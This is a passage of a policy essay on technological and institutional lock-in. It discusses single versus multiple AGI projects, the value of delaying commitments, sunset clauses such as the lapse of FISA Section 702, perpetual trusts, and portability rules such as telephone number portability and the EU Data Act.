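Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues that centralised systems are good at catching up with existing technology but bad at finding new technology. Soviet planners could run standard factories, but when technology was uncertain they lacked local knowledge and had no benchmarks for judging performance. Officials in Moscow directed the work at Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, while inventors in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that were trying many different approaches.

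Japan did better at first with close coordination between manufacturers and their suppliers. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of its research spending went on improving processes. It then fell behind as software became more important than hardware. In the United States, competition policy had made IBM sell its software separately from its machines and had broken up AT&T, which left room for new firms.

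Parallel attempts raise the chance of finding a design that works. If ten teams try independent designs, each with a 10% chance of working, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. This advantage disappears if all ten copy the same design, so having many firms doesn't guarantee many independent attempts.

Frey's evidence comes from cases that differed in many ways besides centralisation. He also cited low scores by large language models on a reasoning test called ARC as a sign that building ever larger systems would not bring breakthroughs, but later models have done far better. His historical evidence is more persuasive, though it partly supports the case for targeting lock-in. Frey does not say that coordination was a mistake in post-war Europe or Japan. It worked for decades and became a problem when countries kept it after conditions had changed. In France, for example,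 planners who had set useful targets for predictable industries could not forecast the computer revolution.

Still, Frey's argument requires conceding that a right to leave cannot replace dispersal among competitors. A monopoly tries fewer designs than ten competitors would, even if its customers could leave tomorrow, and they will not leave if nobody has built anything better. Reversibility is therefore useful only if there is some dispersal.

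### One Western AGI project

A government could probably force AGI developers to merge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the US Defense Production Act lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If used aggressively, these powers might effectively ban the largest training runs outside a government project.

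Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether such a merger would be wise. The table sets out its main considerations.

| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | No Western rival to beat, so less temptation to neglect safety | Regulation could also slow the race, and rivals examine one another's systems and compete to look responsible |
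| Racing with China | Combined computing power could give a longer lead and more time to pause | China might merge its own projects and speed up, while bureaucracy slowed the American one |
| Concentration of power | Checks and balances could limit the project, and companies could sell access to its models | Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose abuses, and the rest of the world would get less access to advanced AI |
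| Protection from theft | Fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them | A bigger prize would attract earlier and stronger attacks, and the government could help several projects defend themselves |

The row on China includes the counterintuitive argument that faster American development could reduce the pressure to race. A two-year lead, unlike a three-month lead, would let a country pause for six months at the most dangerous point without falling behind. But if the merger leads China to speed up by the same amount, the lead does not grow. American politicians might also find it harder to pause after justifying the merger as a way to win.

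Forethought thinks one AGI project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but stresses that the question is very uncertain. It would reconsider if, for instance, only a merged project could keep its models from being stolen, or if regulating several projects proved hopeless. It also denies that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

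The conclusion that matters most for choosing a target is Forethought's view that good and bad versions of a single project differ from each other much more than one project differs from several. A minimal version, for example, would only train the basic models and test their safety, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies to adapt and sell.

### Could it be dissolved?

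Two versions of a single AI project can differ in how easily they could be dissolved, which a count of projects would miss. Suppose the US government absorbs every leading lab, and five years later Congress votes to end the arrangement. The researchers, chips and models would all be inside the project, so Congress would have nobody to hand the work to, and the country would lose its ability to build AI. The minimal version would leave several companies with trained staff and working products, so the country could still build AI after the project ended.

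The same question is awkward for those who prefer several projects. Because the others would carry on, the government could close any one project fairly easily, but it could not stop the race that way. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable system, which would provide a way to slow or stop the race among several projects.

A more recent proposal includes some ways to dissolve the project it would create. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, with the United States and eight other countries as founding members. Members would ban the largest training runs elsewhere, because even a temporary monopoly could allow a pause of a few months at a critical time. The terms would be interim, and permanent ones would replace them within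 five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

The voting rules are less reassuring. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and amending the treaty would take two-thirds, so it could block any amendment to dissolve the project. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and only countries' votes counted towards the total, the American share would rise to about 68%, just over the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty. The main remaining check would be a rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to major decisions. That rule appears in the proposal's summary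 but not in the voting clause of its draft treaty. The draft also doesn't say what happens if the members fail to agree on permanent terms. If the interim terms continued, the country that benefited most from them would have little reason to negotiate.

Intelsat, the model for this proposal, is only partly encouraging. Its members did renegotiate its terms, but agreeing on the new ones and bringing them into force took about four years. Competition also did much to end Intelsat's dominance, and the AGI project would ban the competition that mattered most.

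A second note published the same day, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. The project might return power to others, but that would be its own choice, so an expiry date would bind it only if it chose to comply. The note still recommends a time limit, because people will be better at designing permanent arrangements after more thought and with help from AI.

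The dissolution question therefore strengthens the case against a full national merger. It also somewhat improves the case for an international project, if outsiders have a way to stop it that the project cannot take away. Shared switches and divided keys are steps towards this, but nobody has shown they would work against a government that controlled half the data centres and had already decrypted the model. Until someone does, several regulated projects seem safer, and Forethought's earlier caution about merging them still looks right.

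### When decentralisation fails

Chalmers criticises a group of campaigners who want to move control of AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects, using small models that those communities own. He first objects that nobody has said which communities these are, or how to stop an organised minority from speaking for the rest. The people who attend public design sessions are mostly activists, academics and professionals, not a random sample of those affected. He also asks who would pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes. Communities that cannot do these things by agreement will need a higher authority, or larger companies will outcompete them.

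Chalmers adds a point from Alexis de Tocqueville's nineteenth-century writing on American democracy, that a society can be decentralised and still unfree because neighbours can enforce conformity without government help. The reversible alternative must let one person leave or dissent, which a vote of the whole village does not guarantee.

Chalmers wants several overlapping authorities, none of which controls everything. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared water, forests and fisheries. In eastern Spain, irrigators' associations share out the water within each canal, and a tribunal that has met in Valencia for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. For AI, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify a practice that uses tools its members think unsafe, an insurer could charge the practice more, and a hospital could decline to buy the tools. One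 reader replied that professions have their own interests, and that taxi drivers may call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. In that case, the overlapping authorities could end up defending an old regime.

A third possible target is the number of independent bodies that can say no. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) defend a similar target in *The Digital Gorilla*. They would divide power among people, the state, companies and advanced AI systems, each with some ability to check the others. Part of their reason concerns lock-in, since they observe that rules often arrive after a system's design has had effects that are hard to undo.

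Independent checks help hold a regime accountable, but they do not always make it easier to leave. Each additional body that can refuse a bad AI system may also be able to refuse its replacement. Chalmers also admits that a handful of labs build the most powerful models, and that no number of hospitals and insurers can change this.

### Lock-in worth having

Few people want the abolition of slavery to be easy to reverse. Similarly, Popper says that no majority, however large, should be able to abandon the rule of law that lets voters dismiss a government. A policy against lock-in would be bad if it weakened these protections.

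One reply is that such rules prevent worse lock-ins. An enslaved person cannot leave, and a people without elections cannot remove its rulers, so permanently banning slavery or the abolition of elections keeps more choices open than it closes. Similarly, nearly everyone is tied to the internet's shared protocols, but anyone can build on them without permission. *What is value lock-in?* accepts the paradox that preventing lock-in means locking in values such as reason, empathy and openness to other views. But this reply does not fully explain why slavery should be permanently banned. Slavery would be wrong even if banning it reduced the total number of choices, so the objection shows that reversibility is not the only thing that matters.

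Policy might aim only at harmful lock-in. This would allow a permanent ban on slavery, but officials would have to know in advance which arrangements will prove harmful. Supporters of almost every regime believe theirs is beneficial, and a government allowed to entrench whatever it considers good will have an excuse to entrench itself.

Policy could instead target premature lock-in, which settles a question before people know enough to answer it. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill as saying that humanity should make as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in. In another passage, which appears in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that people should push for open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but that removing the risk altogether would be better.

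A calculation shows when entrenching a rule is premature. Let *p* be the probability that the rule is right, *b* the benefit of protecting it if it is right, and *c* the harm of being stuck with it if it is wrong. Entrenching the rule is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If being stuck with a wrong rule is nine times as bad as failing to protect a right one, people should be more than 90% sure before entrenching it. A rule against slavery passes this test easily, but a permanent rule about whether AI systems can own property would not, because people have barely begun to consider the question. Even a rule that passes might be better left open for a while if waiting does little harm and people are still learning.

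Policy cannot target only premature lock-in either, because lock-in can be harmful without being premature. A dictator might think for thirty years before making a cruel system permanent, and the British kept their coal wagons long after critics had explained their faults. Before a commitment, policy should avoid settling things early, because nobody knows for certain which option will prove harmful. Afterwards there is evidence about how the regime works, so policy can concentrate on the most harmful lock-ins.

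For the largest questions, MacAskill would extend the first stage into a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good society would be, perhaps for centuries. Stopping impatient groups from settling the matter early might require a very powerful central authority. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares such a plan to bloody revolutions that led to authoritarian regimes, and warns that people may not be able to reach a decentralised future by centralised means (*All Watched Over*, Windows on Theory, 2026). A body strong enough to keep everyone else's options open would need a fixed end date, and other bodies strong enough to enforce it.

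## Delaying commitments and making them expire

A government can try to avoid lock-in by putting off a commitment until it knows more, or by making one that ends on a set date unless someone renews it. But it may lose benefits by waiting, and people who gain from a temporary arrangement often manage to keep it.

### Power comes early and knowledge comes late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people could easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because many effects appear only after a technology is on sale and people have fitted other activities around it. Studying a prototype for longer may therefore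 reveal little.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which later writers tend to neglect, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He preferred decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and called the expense of remedying a mistake its "control cost". He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

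Suppose one large power station costs 800, and ten small ones with the same total output cost 100 each. The small ones cost 200 more in total if the country needs all ten. But if planners find after building three that three are enough, they will have spent 300 instead of 800. Building small is cheaper on average if the chance of stopping after three is above 29%.

Planners can also misread the evidence. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which an energy ministry builds extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting growth in demand seems to confirm the forecast. Experts with a stake in a technology can mislead a government too. In the 1930s the foremost authority on lead in the environment, Robert Kehoe, worked for the lead industry, and his findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted continuing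 public criticism of such experts, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence.

Paul David found a similar problem in contests between technical standards. In *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age* (1987), he called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over such a contest at the beginning, when they know the least about the rivals. By the time they know more, a correction costs more, as with Arthur's subsidies. A government that picks a winner early may also create "angry orphans", David's term for users left with equipment that nobody supports any longer.

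David therefore wanted governments to keep options open, even for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like. He accepted that waiting burdens people today, so the right length of delay depends on how quickly useful knowledge is arriving. In the hypothetical benefits office, the government could have tried the agents in three regions, kept caseworkers everywhere else, and published the errors that both made.

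### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that people could develop now or later but could never restore once developed. If people will learn more in the meantime about what the area is worth, the chance to use that knowledge is a reason to delay development. This is true even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

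Suppose a ministry is considering a regime that yields 10 in its first year. After that, it yields either another 100, with probability 0.6, or a loss of 150, with probability 0.4. If the ministry adopts it now and can never leave, the expected value is 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 10.

If the ministry waits a year, it loses the first 10. If it learns nothing in that year, adopting the regime afterward is worth 60 − 60 = 0, so adopting now would be better. But if it learns which case is true before committing, it can adopt the regime only in the good case, which makes waiting worth 0.6 × 100 = 60.

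Now suppose the ministry can adopt immediately and pay an exit cost *c* to leave if the regime turns out badly. The expected value is 10 + 60 − 0.4*c*, or 70 − 0.4*c*, as long as *c* is less than the loss of 150 that leaving would avoid. Early adoption beats waiting only if *c* is below 25.

This calculation also helps to estimate what a safeguard is worth. If keeping some caseworkers reduces the exit cost from 100 to 10, early adoption becomes worth 66 instead of 30, before subtracting the cost of the caseworkers. A ministry that has already decided to adopt should pay up to 36 to keep them. But adopting with this safeguard is better than waiting only if the caseworkers cost less than 6.

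A rival may take the choice away while the ministry waits. For example, a foreign supplier might set the standard that everyone has to follow. If the probability of losing the choice is *q*, and the payoff is then zero, the value of waiting falls to 60(1 − *q*).

| Chance that a rival takes the choice away | Value of waiting | Early adoption is better if the exit cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 25 |
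| 25% | 45 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 100 |
| 75% | 15 | 137.5 |

When *q* is above about 83%, even an irreversible commitment beats waiting. This is the best argument for moving early in a race, and it gives anyone selling early adoption a reason to exaggerate the threat from rivals. An agreement between rivals can make waiting worthwhile again by lowering *q*. Cutting *q* from 75% to 25%, for example, would triple the value of waiting.

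The example favours delay by assuming that a year of waiting reveals the truth. If the ministry relies instead on a trial that gives the right answer with probability *a* in both cases, waiting is worth 120*a* − 60, ignoring rivals. That is 36 if the trial is right 80% of the time, but less than the 10 from irreversible adoption if it is right less than about 58% of the time. If the effects appear only in use, someone also has to use the technology before anyone can learn them. One country can learn from its neighbours' mistakes, but not if every country waits for the others. A small trial with real users is often better than either waiting or adopting everywhere.

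### Preparing to regulate AI

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They start from four assumptions:

1. AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
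4. Governments will take years to build the institutions that can provide this oversight.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. More radically, they would have governments put almost unlimited money and effort into preparation, on the grounds that even a 5% chance that a measure helped would justify its cost. That argument is incomplete, because a measure may also have a small chance of doing serious harm, and the same high stakes would make that harm larger.

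Most of their policies are ways to gather information or build expertise. Developers would publish their safety plans and report more sensitive details privately to the government. The law would protect employees who warn about serious dangers, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also test models, hire more experts and help companies protect their models from theft.

They also want rules that officials can update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying one of the best reasoning systems. A regulator could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass a new law.

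For the same reason, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse such a ban or to fill the gap with federal rules. The Senate removed the proposal from a bill by 99 votes to 1.

Bullock (2026) accepts that people who are confident in the benefits of strict regulation will think the plan's preparations do not go far enough. The plan also has a problem for people who are unsure of those benefits, because delaying regulation does not delay adoption. Winter and Bullock warn that a regulatory regime is hard to change once a government has chosen it, but an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers also finds it hard to change course. While the government gathers reports and keeps its legal options open, *c* may be rising in thousands of offices.

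The plan therefore needs a way to slow the steps that would be hardest to undo. Winter and Bullock's "if-then commitments", which take effect only when a specified event occurs, could help. For example, an agency might have to stop dismissing caseworkers once too few remain to handle a month's claims by hand. Someone still has to choose the trigger, and one reader of Bullock's article said that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

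Another objection is that the new powers will themselves persist. Winter and Bullock admit that regulators given new powers may start seeing problems that call for using them. They reply that their proposals mostly concern information and expertise, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, and suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

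These limits are sensible, but they depend on effective supervision. Another reader argued that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, which held that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, would make it harder to build an expert and independent staff. Information powers can also be hard to give up, as the history of American surveillance law shows. With an expiry date, supporters of a power would at least have to defend it again.

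### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after about 19 years. He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no right to bind them. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, so the people who had agreed to a law would by then no longer be a majority. He also concluded that no generation should run up debts it could not repay within the same period.

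Jefferson anticipated the reply that people can simply repeal a law they dislike. He answered that unequal representation, factions, bribery and private interests stand in the way. Pierson makes much the same point about political lock-in. The waqf is an even clearer example of what Jefferson feared, because its founder could bind the charity's managers for centuries after his death.

In his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison argued that a government that regularly lapsed would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave a dangerous gap before the next one began. He expected that as laws neared expiry, property that depended on them would lose value, and people who stood to gain from their end would fight those who wanted to keep them. He also pointed out that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as defence against a conqueror.

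Madison also objected, as a matter of principle, that if people are bound only by laws they have expressly accepted, each new member of society would have to consent even to majority rule. He thought it more reasonable to assume that people silently consent to a law they could repeal but do not. But he liked Jefferson's principle as a warning to the living not to burden later generations unfairly.

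Madison was right to object to a uniform expiry rule. Under Jefferson's 19-year limit, the constitutional amendment that abolished American slavery in 1865 would have lapsed in 1884, when many white southern politicians would have welcomed its end. But Madison's argument that people consent to a law by not repealing it is weak when a small group can block repeal. Expiry dates make more sense for particular laws, especially those that give power to the people who would otherwise have to vote to end them.

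### What happens when a law comes due

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas otherwise critics would need one to end it. The clause has little effect if legislatures renew laws out of habit. If a law runs for *n* years at a time and its chance of renewal each time is *r*, it lasts *n*/(1 − *r*) years on average. A five-year law with a 50% chance of renewal lasts ten years on average, and one with a 90% chance lasts fifty.

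The American record on sunset clauses is mixed. The table lists well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so it cannot show how often the clauses work.

| Law | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First Bank of the United States, 1791 | 20 years | Lapsed in 1811 after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate; Congress created a second bank in 1816 |
| Sedition Act, 1798 | Under 3 years | Lapsed in 1801, on the last full day of President Adams's term |
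| Federal Reserve Banks, 1913 | 20 years | Congress removed the limit in 1927 |
| Ban on many semi-automatic weapons, 1994 | 10 years | Lapsed in 2004 |
| Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, 2001 | About 4 years | Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 |
| Income tax cuts, 2001 | About 10 years | Congress extended them, then made most of them permanent in 2013 |

The First Bank shows that expiry can be a mistake as well as a safeguard. The government had trouble managing its finances without a national bank during the War of 1812, and Madison, by then president, later signed the law that created another. The tax cuts show a different weakness, because their expiry date helped Congress comply with budget rules even though many supporters always meant the cuts to last.

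Critics had more success with Section 215, one of the remaining Patriot Act powers, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After it lapsed briefly in June 2015, Congress restored it but banned the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020 after the two houses failed to agree on a renewal, although agencies could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

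Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a larger test. Congress passed it in 2008 to authorise part of a surveillance programme begun under President George W. Bush. It lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and officials can search them without a warrant. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), members of both parties have pushed for more privacy protections at every renewal.

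Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In the 2024 debate, an amendment requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House by a vote of 212 to 212.

The law was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. An attempt to extend it for five years failed, and Congress moved the deadline to 30 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. Conservative Republicans also held up the House speaker's proposal for a three-year extension, according to Grayer's *FISA* (2026). Congress moved the deadline again, to 12 June, but the House then rejected another temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, and the law lapsed.

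The vote shows how an expiry date shifts power towards a law's critics. A tie was not enough for them in 2024, when they were trying to change the law, but it would have been enough in 2026, when the law needed a majority to survive. Brookings had hoped, in *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), that the expiry would give Congress an active role in oversight, but a dispute about one appointment helped to cause the lapse. Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, an official without national security experience, as temporary head of national intelligence had stopped the negotiations.

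The surveillance continued because a special court approves the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing approvals remain valid until they run out. The court had last approved the procedures on 17 March 2026, so collection could continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally have to show a court probable cause for each target.

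Some senators feared that companies would refuse to cooperate after the lapse. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, notes that Yahoo tried this in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, and the court ordered it to comply. Congress later strengthened the rule that keeps existing orders in force. This rule weakens the expiry date by giving the agencies nine more months, but it probably also made voting against renewal easier, because the surveillance would not end overnight.

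Supporters used those months to look for another way to pass the renewal. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act before the newly elected Congress met, because he expected it to pass "a very different 702". Privacy campaigners wanted to wait for the same reason. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, as saying he had never felt so close to real reform.

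In early December the law had still not been restored, although collection continued, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that the defence bill was itself in danger of failing for the first time in decades.

The expiry date gave critics bargaining power, even if Congress eventually renews the law unchanged. But it could not force a separate debate on the merits. A sunset clause also works only if officials and courts accept that the power has ended, and the government might yet try to get round this one. The Congressional Research Service reports that in June two senior senators urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

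### How American states let trusts last for ever

English and American law once limited how long owners could control property after their death. English judges developed the rule against perpetuities from a case decided in 1682. Under the rule, a future right to property was valid only if it was certain to take full effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the owner created the right. The rule did not directly limit how long a trust could last, but in practice it stopped families from tying up property indefinitely. Charitable trusts could still be permanent.

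Suppose a woman puts money in trust for her descendants when her youngest grandchild is two. If that grandchild lives to 90, the trust can usually last 109 years: the 88 years until the grandchild dies, plus another 21. The rule against perpetuities lets her provide for relatives she knows and for the early years of the next generation, but not for descendants born centuries later.

Tax law gave rich families a reason to want longer trusts. In 1986 Congress introduced a new tax on wealth that skips a generation, but exempted the first $1 million from each donor. Money in an exempt trust could avoid estate tax at every later death for as long as state law let the trust continue. If money outside such a trust were taxed at 40% at each death, 21.6% of it would remain after three deaths. A trust that avoided those taxes would be 4.6 times as large, before counting growth on the money it saved.

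South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and Delaware largely abolished it for trusts in 1995. Other states followed, often at the urging of local banks and lawyers who wanted the business. A family doesn't have to live in a state to create a trust there, so residents of a state that kept the rule could still create perpetual trusts in another state and pay their fees there.

The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach measured the effect of abolishing the rule against perpetuities in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), using reports that banks and trust companies file with federal regulators. They estimated that by 2003 abolition had raised a state's trust assets by an average of about $6 billion, or 20%, which implied that roughly $100 billion had moved to states without the rule. States that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts gained no measurable business.

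In later work, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found no sign that states without the rule had attracted trust money before the 1986 tax change. This suggests that most donors wanted to save tax and relatively few cared enough about controlling their descendants to move money for that alone. Their trusts may still last for centuries. If each descendant has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a trust for one child will have 1,024 beneficiaries in the generation born 300 years later. Trustees can usually sell and reinvest the assets, so these trusts are less rigid than a waqf that required its land to keep growing cabbages. But the founder's terms may still determine who receives the money and on what conditions.

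### A limit that has to last

Rules against permanence have to be durable themselves, and the fate of the rule against perpetuities shows how difficult that is. Jefferson's proposed 19-year limit on laws had the same problem. If it had been an ordinary law, it would have expired with all the others, and the next legislature could have passed permanent laws. If it had been permanent, it would have let the dead bind the living, which it was meant to prevent.

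A permanent limit may still be justified if, like a ban on slavery, it keeps more choices open than it closes. But its opponents need to succeed only once to remove it. If a legislature has a 2% chance of abolishing the limit each year, the limit has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years.

Putting a limit in a constitution can make it harder to abolish without making it harder to evade. Nevada's constitution has banned perpetuities since 1864, except for charitable purposes. In 2002 voters rejected a proposal to repeal the ban. Three years later the legislature allowed trusts to last for 365 years, and the ban then did little to limit private trusts.

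Limits probably last longer when the people who would profit from removing them cannot do so on their own. A federal limit on how long trusts can last would end the competition between states, though bankers could still lobby Congress to repeal it. Reducing the profit may be more effective. From 2011 the Obama administration proposed ending the tax exemption for these trusts after 90 years. This would have removed much of the reason for creating a perpetual trust without requiring any state to restore the old rule, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

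## Making it possible to leave: portability, interoperability and competition law

An expiry date achieves little if customers have no alternative when it arrives. Governments can make it easier to leave a supplier by letting customers take their data with them, making rival systems work together, stopping suppliers from favouring their own products, or funding an alternative. The best evidence that any of these measures works comes from telephone number portability, which lets customers keep their numbers when they switch providers.

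### Keeping the phone number

Until 1993, an American business that changed the company carrying its toll-free calls had to give up its toll-free number, because local telephone companies routed each call by the three digits after 800, which identified the carrier. A mail-order firm that had printed its number on every catalogue had good reason to stay. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 had opened the market to rivals such as MCI, but the prospect of losing their numbers still discouraged AT&T's customers from switching. On 1 May 1993, a new routing system, which the federal regulator had ordered, let businesses keep their numbers when they changed carriers.

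Portability was not certain to lower prices. Carriers had to charge old and new customers the same price, so switching costs gave them two opposite incentives. They could charge more because existing customers were stuck, or charge less to win new customers who would be stuck later. The market was growing fast, so the second incentive might have been stronger, in which case portability would have raised prices. Cabral concludes in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* that switching costs make a very competitive market more competitive and a less competitive one even less so.

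Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, tested this on 219 contracts that AT&T filed for large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free services, while others covered only services that had always been portable and served as a comparison group. After May 1993, prices fell on the contracts with toll-free services, and fell more where those services made up a larger share of the contract. Prices in the comparison group did not change significantly. Toll-free services that AT&T and MCI sold separately showed the same pattern. Viard estimates that portability cut toll-free prices by about 14% for the average customer.

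The regulator had also let customers cancel any contract of this type in force on the day portability began. That probably helped, since a portable number is of little use to someone with two years left on a contract. But the right to cancel also covered the comparison group, so it cannot easily explain why only toll-free services became cheaper.

American mobile customers gained the same right in November 2003. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, found that average list prices then fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Every major market changed at once, leaving none for comparison, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Verizon, which had the best network, and AT&T, which had the worst, cut prices by almost the same percentage, but Verizon's average market share rose by 1.3 percentage points while AT&T's fell by 4.2.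 This suggests that some customers had put up with a poor network to keep their number.

### Why a copy of the data is worth less

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company. They can also ask the company to send the data directly to a competitor, where this is technically feasible. The right has had much less effect than number portability. In its 2020 review of the law, the European Commission said the right was still not being used to its full potential.

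In *The right to data portability in practice* (2019), Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson made 230 data portability requests to companies and received files in many different formats, not all of which met the law's requirements. In *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services and found that the most popular ones let users export more data than smaller competitors did. Companies that feared losing customers this way would presumably hand over as little as possible. Syrmoudis and colleagues think the large services could let users export more because no infrastructure existed for moving data directly from one service to another.

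A phone number works on a new network immediately because every network uses the same numbering system. A file of old messages is useful only if the new service can read it and if it contains what the user would otherwise miss. But neither study counted how many people had tried to leave, so the right may also have had little effect because most users were content.

### Converters between rival systems

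If two systems use different standards, a converter can connect them. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn studied a famous example in *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988). In the 1880s Thomas Edison's companies supplied American city centres with direct current, which was too expensive to send far. Their rivals used alternating current, which could travel long distances because transformers could raise it to a high voltage. Without a converter, a city company that wanted cheap power from a distant station would have had to replace its own equipment and its customers' motors.

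The rotary converter, which a former Edison employee developed in 1888, converted between alternating and direct current. A company could now generate alternating current at a large station, feed it into the old direct-current network and replace that network gradually, without having to persuade all its customers to change at once. Manhattan's last direct-current customers kept their supply until 2007.

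The converter helped alternating current win because it let companies that had invested in direct current adopt the new system cheaply. A converter can thus end one lock-in while speeding up the next, which is welcome only if the winning system is at least as good.

A shared standard reduces the number of converters needed to move records between services. If ten AI assistants each store their users' records in a different format, moving records between every pair takes 90 one-way converters. If all ten can also read and write one common format, 20 are enough. This saving matters less than it did, because AI agents can now write such software cheaply, as the translation of Bun suggests. But an agent cannot convert records that the old supplier refuses to release.

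### What the EU requires of cloud providers

The EU's Data Act tries to give business customers portability and interoperability. It entered into force on 11 January 2024 and has applied since 12 September 2025. According to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, providers of cloud software and development platforms must offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format. Providers of basic computing and storage must help a departing customer get comparable results from a new service of the same type. This duty covers only features that both services share, so a customer who relies on a feature that exists nowhere else can still be locked in.

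Mondaq's *The EU Data Act’s Switching Framework* sets out what each contract must contain. The notice period is at most two months, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. The customer can retrieve data for at least another 30 days, and the provider must then erase it. A customer who gave two months' notice on 12 January 2027 could expect to finish moving by 11 April. The customer's own work may take longer, as it often does when a company replaces an AI model.

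Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers no more for switching than the switch costs the provider. From that date they may charge nothing, including for transferring data out of their systems. Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January, with other migration costs still in play* lists the costs customers will still have to pay. The table uses invented amounts for a medium-sized company.

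| Cost of leaving | Amount | Effect of the Data Act from 12 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The old provider's charges for the move | €40,000 | The Act bans them |
| Engineers to rebuild and test applications | €250,000 | Smaller if open interfaces and exports work well |
| Paying two providers during the move | €60,000 | Smaller if the move is quick |
| Penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early | €100,000 | Providers may still charge it |
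| Retraining staff | €50,000 | None |

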